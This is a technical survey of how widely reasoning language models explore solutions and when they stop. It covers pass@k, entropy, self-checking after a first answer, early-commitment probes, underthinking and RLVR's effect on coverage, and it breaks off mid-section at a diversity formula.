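# How widely reasoning models search, and why they settle early

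## What search breadth means and how it is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. Search breadth is the number of distinct approaches or solutions it tries in that chain. A model that searches too narrowly can miss a correct answer it could have found, and one that searches too widely keeps computing after it has solved the problem. Developers rarely set breadth directly. It results from the examples the model imitated in training, the rewards it received, and how much text it had room to write.

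### How a reasoning model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a model family with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which makes it a convenient example. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge. The second batch included some thinking traces, so even a base model may have learned from a good deal of worked reasoning before anyone trains it to reason.

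The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example solutions, including their long chains of thought. The Olmo team then added preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker one, to train the model to prefer the strong model's answer.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), differs from the earlier ones because the model has no solution to copy. The model makes a complete attempt at a problem, called a rollout. A program or another model, called the verifier, scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues used a program that tidies up the final answer and compares it with a reference, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, they ran test cases. For open-ended chat, they had another language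 model give a score between 0 and 1, which is much looser verification.

A raw score is hard to interpret by itself, since a right answer means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. The common algorithm GRPO therefore compares several rollouts on the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 per question. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right rollout has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. DeepSeek's version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes these advantages about 1.73 and −0.58, but the Olmo team left that division out. Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it for those with negative ones. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the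 problem.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. With a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer receives the same reward whether the model reached it on the first approach or after three different ones.

Developers order the training stages differently. DeepSeek-AI trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, on the hypothesis that human examples of reasoning might limit exploration. Whatever the order, rollouts take a lot of compute. Olmo's averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that generating them took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. That is a strong reason to cap rollout length, but the caps also affect when a model stops.

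### Inside a chain, across samples, across agents

Breadth can appear inside a single chain of thought. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, its chains grew longer and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. DeepSeek-AI highlights an example in which an intermediate version of the model, solving an equation with nested square roots, breaks off with "wait" and starts again with the same step, squaring both sides. Counting the word "wait", as DeepSeek-AI did during training, therefore measures how often the model interrupts itself, not how many approaches it tries. To count approaches, a person or another model has to read the chain and judge where one approach ends and a different one begins, and two readers may well disagree.

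Breadth can also appear across samples. Language models choose each token partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different chains, neither with access to the other. Repeated sampling often improves accuracy even without an outside check. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on single attempts and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek-AI took the most common answer across its samples.

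Search breadth has most recently been measured across groups of agents. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the orchestrator, can create sub-agents, give each a piece of the task and collect their results. The team had to train against what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator defaults to doing everything with a single agent. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the parallelism rate, which is the average number of sub-agents running at once. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean a broad search, because ten sub-agents may be fetching ten files for the same plan. It doesn't guarantee a faster job either. Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate in the benchmark, but running agents in parallel saved it no more time than it saved Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was slightly lower.

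Breadth at one level is poor evidence of breadth at the others. A model could consider four approaches in every chain and still give the same answer on every request. It could also follow only one approach per chain but choose a different one on each request.

A model's default is whatever it does most often when the prompt leaves a choice open. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tests for defaults with puzzles that have several correct solutions. It defines the default as the correct solution a model gives most often in 32 requests, so a default is not an error. If two solutions were equally likely, the more frequent one would still make up about 57% of the 32 answers on average, by chance alone. Hou and Tang therefore measure a model's preference against 57% instead of 50%.

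### When stopping early is a fault

Premature convergence means settling on an answer or approach when further search would have been worth the extra compute. Stopping early is therefore not enough on its own to count as premature convergence.

Whether a model stops too early depends partly on how much a right answer is worth. Suppose its first candidate answer is 70% likely to be right, and another independent attempt would use 5,000 more tokens and raise the chance of a right final answer to 80%. The expected gain is a tenth of the value of a right answer, so the attempt is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than 50,000 tokens. A right answer to a passing question is probably worth less than that, so stopping is correct even though the model will be wrong 30% of the time. If the question is about a fault in software that many people depend on, a right answer is very likely worth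 more, and stopping at the same odds would be premature.

The 80% figure also assumes that the right answer can usually be identified when only one of the two attempts is right. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, independently, then both are right in 49% of cases, exactly one in 42%, and neither in 9%. A perfect verifier would raise accuracy to 91%, while choosing at random between the two answers would leave it at 70%, the same as a single attempt. Reaching 80% requires picking the right answer in roughly three-quarters of the cases where only one attempt is right. More search therefore helps only if the model or a verifier can recognise the better answer. If the second attempt repeats the first one's mistake, the attempts aren't independent and the gain is smaller.

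Economists have a general rule for this kind of decision. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply it to language models by treating each new sample as a box that costs something to open and holds a reward of unknown size. The rule sets a threshold τ at the point where the expected gain from one more box just covers its price:

E[max(0, v − τ)] = c

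where v is the reward in the next box and c the cost of opening it. The searcher stops as soon as the best reward so far reaches τ. Since nobody knows the spread of rewards in advance, the three researchers estimated the threshold while sampling. Their method matched the quality of a fixed number of samples while generating 15 to 35% fewer. It had one large advantage over a model in the middle of a chain of thought: a separate reward model scored every sample. A reasoning model working alone has only its own estimate of how good its candidate is, and that estimate may be off.

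Satisficing, a term Herbert Simon introduced in 1955, means searching for an option that meets an aspiration level without trying to optimise. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) judge this strategy typically inferior when the risks are known but often highly effective under real uncertainty.

Work on agents makes a similar distinction. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, runs an agent several times on the same input and compares its internal activations at the same step. If they are similar, the agent has settled on one reading of the task. Mehta calls this commitment premature only when it prevents a useful revision. Evidence that models usually stop after their first candidate is therefore not enough to show premature convergence. A researcher also has to show what continuing the search would have gained and how much more computation it would have taken.

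### Counting successes with pass@k

The most common measure across samples is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

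pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible trios, of which 56 contain only failures. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.533. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula, gives 0.488, and Chen and colleagues showed that it comes out too low consistently. Averaging over all the problems in a test gives the model's score, which people also read as coverage: the share of problems it can reach in k attempts.

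When k is large, pass@k picks up very rare successes. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@100 of 63% on it. Base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k when k is large, and the significance of this result depends partly on what pass@k doesn't measure.

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model reached a perfect score with 8,192 attempts per problem, but random guessing among those 30 values would already give a pass@100 of about 97%. How much this matters depends on the test. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) read a random sample of outputs by hand and found sound reasoning behind most correct answers. Their problems came from AIME, where answers are whole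 numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is much less likely to succeed.

Pass@k also doesn't measure reliability. Dragoi and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A succeeds on half its attempts at every problem, while model B always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. At k = 10, A scores 0.999 and B still scores 0.5, which makes A look far superior, although a user who needs to trust the first answer might prefer B. Their alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. A scores 1 at τ = 0.2 and 0 at τ = 0.8, while B scores 0.5 at both. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and as k grows, the weight concentrates near zero, where a problem counts as covered even if attempts rarely succeed.

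Pass@k does not measure how many different methods a model uses. Ten correct attempts give the same pass@k whether they use one method or ten.

### Counting solutions and measuring spread

Hou and Tang measure variety among correct answers with the effective number of solutions, a measure from ecology. It equals 1 / Σq², where q is the share of valid outputs that give a particular solution. Say a puzzle has three solutions and a model gives them with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares add up to 0.54, so the effective number is 1.85, about as much variety as using slightly fewer than two solutions equally. A model that used all three equally would score 3, and one that always gave the same solution would score 1. Dividing the effective number by the number of solutions that exist makes scores comparable across puzzles. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, scored 41.2% on their six-solution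 puzzles, equivalent to using about two and a half of the six equally.

The calculation ignores invalid outputs. A model that failed 30 times out of 32 and found two different solutions with the other two attempts would have an effective number of 2, better than the model in the example above. Hou and Tang therefore report validity alongside the effective number whenever they compare methods. The measure also requires a complete list of the correct solutions, which is available for small puzzles but not for most real tasks. The result also depends on what counts as a solution. In these puzzles, two different lines of reasoning that end in the same arrangement count once.

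Entropy, which can be computed without such a list, is −Σ p log p over the options. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. If three final answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.80 (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split. Researchers also compute the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position and average it along the chain.

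These two entropies can move in opposite directions, so reporting only one can give the wrong general conclusion about breadth. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model given an unusually long run of reinforcement learning, and from the same model before that training. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 with training, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The trained model was less certain of its next token but more consistent in its final answers.

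Answer entropy includes wrong answers, and Wu and colleagues also count unfinished responses as an answer. ProRL's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% over the same comparison, so some of the fall in entropy may reflect fewer scattered errors, which is desirable on a problem with one right answer. Answer entropy also doesn't distinguish between different routes to the same answer.

Token entropy has the opposite problem, in that it responds to differences that may not matter. If a model splits its probability between "so" and "thus", entropy at that position is high even though the choice doesn't affect the approach. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that RLVR mostly changes entropy at positions where the base model was already uncertain and leaves the rest nearly as they were, so averaging across positions can hide a shift at the few points where a chain might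 branch. Deng and colleagues use the rollout branching factor, which is the number of candidate tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability at each step. This is easier to picture than entropy, but it still counts "so" and "thus" as two candidates.

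## What happens after a chain reaches its first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning models benefit from what they write after first stating a complete answer, known as a candidate answer. Across eight open-weight models, the average chain of thought on a 2024 AIME problem ran for about 9,700 tokens before its first candidate answer. The model then wrote about 2,800 more tokens, in which it stated the same answer or a different one two or three more times before replying.

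### Checking that mostly confirms

Kang and colleagues sampled 3,427 chains from each model on five mathematics tests. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model read each chain line by line and marked every line that stated an answer, without judging whether the answer was right. Four people checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. The researchers call the text between one stated answer and the next a reflection, and they sorted reflections by whether and how the answer changed. More than 90% left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%.

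The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer and have nothing to fix. A fairer measure is the chance that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong. That chance was about 4 to 6% for small models that the team fine-tuned itself.

The effect on accuracy varies a good deal between tests. These are averages over the eight models:

| Test | First answer right | Final answer right | Fall in errors | Share of tokens after first answer |
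|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% | 20% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% | 32% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% | 31% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% | 47% |

On MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, the models' final answers had two-fifths fewer errors than their first answers. Extraction mistakes may explain some of this drop. If 6% of the extracted candidates are doubtful, a fair number of the 9% of first answers counted as wrong could have been extracted incorrectly. On the two AIME tests, where far more first answers were wrong, the models fixed very few of them by checking.

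The models also checked most on MATH-500, where they needed to least, with 5.6 candidates per chain compared with 3.7 on AIME 2024. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly reports that reflective steps were most common on MATH-500, and that they often made up a third or more of a chain.

Training on more real corrections did not make two models better at fixing their wrong answers. Kang and colleagues were testing whether models rarely correct themselves because they have seen too few real corrections in training. They fine-tuned both models on chains for the same 6,000 problems, varying the share of chains that contained a real correction from none to all, and accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points for either model. More reflection of any kind in the training examples did help. With the total number of training tokens held equal, models trained on examples that continued to the sixth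 candidate answer were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on examples cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points.

Similarly, nearly all of the improvement from reinforcement learning was in the work before the first answer. In the two models that the team compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3.

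Outside mathematics, *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, on writing trick questions that obeyed explicit rules. When a question failed, the model had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but the second figure counts successes from both attempts, so it couldn't have fallen. About 85% of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first.

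Models sometimes recover from a wrong first answer. In an experiment in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers let a model answer, then restarted its reasoning with the word "Wait". On some problems the success rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds. These jumps were sparse and uneven, so such recovery is unreliable.

### Errors that carry over

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, argue that later solutions are often harmful. They compared the first complete solution in each chain with later ones on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They left out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, 79.9% of the remaining cases were wrong both times, 13.0% went from right to wrong, and 7.1% went from wrong to right. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right in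 all ten combinations of model and test. When the first solution was wrong, later ones reached the right answer about 1 to 8% of the time, close to Kang and colleagues' estimate.

The damage is harder to reconcile with *First Try Matters*, where the final answer was more accurate than the first in 35 of 40 pairings of model and test. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues looked at the later solutions, while Kang and colleagues looked at the model's final answer. A model can write a faulty second solution and still return to its first answer.

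Jiang and colleagues argue that later solutions are worse because errors lead to more errors. They used a language model to judge whether each error in a chain resulted from an earlier one. Linked errors form a tree, and all the trees in a solution form the "forest of errors" in the paper's title. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, and its later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each.

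The team also inserted prompts that pointed out an early error. During its first solution, Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67% of the time. In later solutions, it usually made what the team calls a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. This suggests that the model increasingly treats its own earlier text as settled.

RED addresses this in two ways. During the first solution, when the model is uncertain, RED steers it away from the words it would write after admitting a mistake. It also ends the reasoning once several differently worded prompts produce the same answer. On AIME 2025, RED raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.1% to 63.3% and halved the number of tokens it used. Across six models and five tests, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 5.6 points.

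RED changes the first solution as well as dropping later ones, so these gains don't show that dropping later solutions improves accuracy. When Kang and colleagues simply stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Most of RED's accuracy gain probably comes from the steering, and most of its savings from the early stop.

### Whether a bad opening traps the model

If errors carry over, the first few hundred tokens might decide the outcome. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) call this tunnel vision in *ParaThinker*. They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, taking chains that had ended in a wrong answer and keeping only the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens. The model continued from each opening 16 times, and accuracy fell as the flawed opening got longer.

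Wen and colleagues conclude that early tokens lock the model in. But accuracy would fall in this experiment even if no opening locked the model in. Suppose half of all openings are good and lead to a right answer 60% of the time, while the other half are poor and lead to one 20% of the time. Fresh chains then succeed 40% of the time. Poor openings account for two-thirds of failed chains, so new continuations from the openings of failed chains succeed only 33% of the time, even though every opening can still lead to a right answer. And if the experimenters kept the whole of a wrong chain, accuracy would be close to zero by construction.

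A test of lock-in would need to include openings of the same lengths from chains that ended well, and to check whether the model ever drops the flawed step. The experiment did neither, so it shows that openings matter but not how often a model can recover from a bad one.

Starting a new chain may work better than extending the first one. Wen and colleagues found that a single chain soon stopped improving with a larger token budget, while a majority vote over several independent chains with the same total budget kept improving. They also trained models to write several separate lines of reasoning and merge them. With eight lines, accuracy rose by 12.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but both used many more tokens.

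In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) observed a model abandoning wrong early answers. The 3.5-billion-parameter model writes no chain of thought. It passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, and the researchers can read its preferred answer after every pass. They tested it on 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked what starfish are, it first spread its probability over the four options, then leaned towards "fish", and finally moved to "echinoderm".

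The model changed its preferred answer in this way in 32% of cases. In 72% of these changes, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 33% expected from a random pick among the three wrong options. Only 52% of the changes ended at the right answer. These results come from one small model on a made-up quiz, but they show an early lean towards a superficially plausible answer that later computation can reverse.

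### How early the answer is fixed

A model may settle on an answer well before it writes one. Researchers look for this by cutting a chain short and forcing the model to answer, or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly calls for recall, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the chain. Another language model that read only the text could not predict it until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The models therefore committed early most clearly on questions they could largely answer from memory, where stopping early does little harm. Ending chains on the probe's signal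 saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Confidence in the eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For Google's gemma-4-26B, the jump came after 13 to 23% of the chain, depending on the test, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Text after the jump had little effect on the answer, even when that text expressed doubt about it. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers after the jump in chains from gpt-oss-20b, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they cut the chain at the jump and altered a fifth of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61%.

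In a good share of chains, the model did search before the jump, becoming briefly confident of one or more other answers and then revising them. But separate chains on the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses, so a second attempt is less independent of the first than it looks. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median overlap between two chains' sets of guesses was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets.

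Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could already solve without reasoning, and chains that did not greatly raise its confidence in the correct answer. Their sample therefore over-represents successful chains and can't be used to estimate how often a model commits to a wrong answer. Models can commit to wrong answers, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment by the model's own eventual answer, whether right or wrong. Puzzles with several correct solutions offer a cleaner test of early commitment.

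A probe may pick up the next word instead of a decision, because a model's activations have to contain a name just before the model writes it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using a synthetic task where chains discuss several candidates. At the token before a wrong candidate, a probe trained to predict the next name was right 97% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22% of the time, barely above chance.

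Han and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next option, even before the chain had mentioned any option. This supports the finding that answers to knowledge questions are readable early, but a readable answer doesn't prove that the model has stopped considering others. Forced answers have a similar weakness, because the forcing prompt can make a model commit when it would have kept deliberating.

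### Switching too often

Some chains fail in the opposite way, by dropping approaches too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They split each chain from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview into "thoughts" at the points where the model actually changed approach. On AIME 2024, wrong responses contained 418% more switches than right ones and used 225% more tokens.

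Hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors, so the team checked whether the abandoned thoughts had been any good. Two other models judged whether each thought could lead to the right answer. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one that could. The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after the first such thought:

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

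Here N is the number of wrong responses, Tᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response with no correct thought scores 0, since it contained nothing worth pursuing. In one example, the first thought was correct and ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. On AIME 2024, the average score was 65.0% for QwQ and 37.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

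The score probably overstates the fault, because the judging models were given the correct answer, which makes it easier to recognize a promising half-finished idea. The model writing the chain doesn't have the answer, so when it leaves a sound approach after 400 tokens, it may have no way to distinguish that approach from a dead end.

An experiment that reduced switching between thoughts gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea didn't help. QwQ's pass@16 also rose, from 62.7% to 74.0%, so switching less within each chain let it solve more problems across 16 attempts. DeepSeek-R1's pass@16 did not change.

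Later work supports the diagnosis. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports more underthinking on harder MATH-500 problems and in wrong answers. *SteadyThought* (2026) reports that models often reach a reliable thought early, then switch thoughts many more times. Its method trains models to stay with promising thoughts while still letting them explore.

Underthinking and the tendency to confirm first answers can occur in the same chain, because they mostly affect different parts of it. Before the first answer, a model may jump between half-developed approaches. Once it has an answer, it mostly repeats or rechecks it. Counting switches over the whole chain mixes these two parts, and a penalty on switching that helps before the first answer could make the model even less likely to abandon a wrong answer afterward.

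### When to keep the first answer

In Kang and colleagues' stopping experiment, a small detector ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. Averaged over the five tests, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and length from 15,125 tokens to 10,601. Continuing past the first answer therefore added 3.8 points of accuracy and used about 4,500 more tokens, or roughly 119,000 tokens per additional correct answer. That figure ranged from about 92,000 on AIME 2025 to 162,000 on AMC. For a casual question, this favours keeping the first answer.

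Choosing the stopping point in hindsight makes stopping early look more effective. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut chains from six models at many points and sampled 16 answers at each. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy, and the full chain was 9 points less accurate than that point. But they identified that point using the correct answer, which a model doesn't have while it is reasoning. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements also overstates peak accuracy, because some measurements are high by chance. This is especially a problem on multiple-choice questions, and the largest loss, 17 points, was on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. Their more useful finding is that later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged.

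All of these experiments measure the value of the text that models write after an answer, and most of that text repeats earlier reasoning. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a different approach would have achieved. On AIME 2025, 38% of first answers were wrong, and further checking removed only about one error in twenty. If a correct answer matters there, it is premature to accept the first one, even after the model has rechecked it.

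A fresh attempt is a better use of the tokens, which is one reason researchers now train models to restart. It takes about as many tokens as reaching the first answer did, and it may repeat some of the same wrong guesses. Repeated attempts help most when a verifier can pick out the right answer.

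## What repeated sampling shows about reinforcement learning

Researchers can use repeated attempts to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. The success rate on single attempts measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while hundreds of attempts show whether it can solve the problem at all. On many tests, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more reliable but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts.

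An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 10% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The trained model's pass@1 is 45%, compared with 10% for the base model. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model's chance of solving each one is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%, so its pass@64 is also 99.9%, while the trained model's is about 50%. The base model scores higher with seven or more attempts per problem.

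The curves would still cross if the trained model solved the second problem once in a thousand attempts. Its pass@64, averaged over both problems, would then be 53%, and it would need several thousand attempts per problem to get close to 100%. A crossover at moderate k therefore doesn't show whether training removed a solution or only made it rare.

### The crossover in practice

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after GRPO training with a right-or-wrong reward. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved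 about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. They found a similar pattern in code generation and visual mathematics.

In a separate training run on olympiad-level mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Changing the algorithm made little difference, since with each of six RLVR algorithms the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

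Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this on a smaller scale. It examines 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

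Distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains of thought, had the opposite effect to reinforcement learning. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples per problem that Yue and colleagues tested. The stronger model supplied solutions that the smaller one might never have sampled by itself.

### What training gains and loses

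In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues counted the problems that models became able or unable to solve after RLVR. They drew up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, both before and after the training. Most of the starting models had already been trained by distillation, so most of these comparisons are not with raw base models.

| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
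|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. It could explain the imbalance for Phi-4, but the one for ProRL is far too large.

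The losses are also small compared with the number of problems the models could solve both before and after training. ProRL lost about 7% of the problems its starting model could solve. On AIME 2024, an earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3% of the problems with 8,192 attempts, compared with 93.3% for its starting model, a difference of only three problems out of 30.

The training method seems to matter more than the choice of problems. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Across MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, with 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned copy solved 92 problems that the original model had not and failed 45 that it had, while the DAPO copy gained 43 and lost 107. On the two AIME tests, however, DAPO raised pass@256 by one or two problems.

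Answer entropy fell in all five pairs of models that Wu and colleagues compared, even in the two where token entropy rose, ProRL and DAPO-Qwen-32B. In DAPO-Qwen-32B, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

### The coverage wall

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, found that coverage was about the same before and after training when each model was sampled at its best temperature (temperature controls how random sampling is). They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and reported results mainly for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They sampled 64 answers per MATH-500 problem at a range of temperatures. Before training, a high temperature hurt accuracy on easy problems and helped slightly on hard ones. Afterward, temperature made little difference.

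The model improved mostly on problems it already solved some of the time. Test problems with a success rate of about 60% gained the most, around 35 points. No test problem went from unsolved to solved, which Qin and colleagues call a coverage wall.

To find out which skill had improved, the study used another language model to check whether each solution contained the essential steps, and then whether it carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. GRPO mainly improved execution, by reducing elementary errors in arithmetic and logic. That helps explain the wall, since more careful execution doesn't help a model that has no workable plan. However, MATH-500 problems usually have only one main approach, so this test can't show whether training removed alternative plans.

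The team then built an artificial task in which they could change the causes one at a time. Each problem describes a starting state and, indirectly, a sequence of actions that the model has to work out and apply in order. This is like following a path through a tree of possible solutions. In pretraining, extra tokens hinted at the right actions, but these hints were unreliable in the problems used for reinforcement learning. Like the mathematics models, a small model trained this way became much more reliable but gained only a little coverage.

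Coverage grew more when the team removed the misleading hints, reduced the number of possible actions or provided four times as many reinforcement learning problems. So the limit on coverage isn't a fixed property of reinforcement learning. But Qin and colleagues point out that the artificial task has few possible states, so a model is more likely to find new solutions by chance there than in real mathematics.

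### Counting different correct solutions

Coverage doesn't measure how varied a model's solutions are, so *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) estimated variety by drawing 256 samples per problem and grouping chains with similar text. On AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model averaged 4.4 groups of correct chains and 97.1 groups of incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning reduced these to 2.3 and 41.1. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model raised correct groups to 14.4 and reduced incorrect groups to 67.2. Most of the groups lost through reinforcement learning were therefore incorrect, but some correct ones were lost too. Text similarity is a rough measure of variety, since two chains can use the same method in different words.

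*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark that avoids that problem by using verifiers that check each answer and identify which solution it is. Its five domains are graph colouring, arithmetic expressions that reach a target number, short Python functions that return divisors, algebra by a sequence of allowed operations, and meal planning under dietary limits. For graph colouring, the verifier checks that connected points have different colours and records the colouring. For Python, it runs the function and records its outputs, so two programs with the same outputs count as one solution.

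The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different:

PCMD = 1 − Σq²

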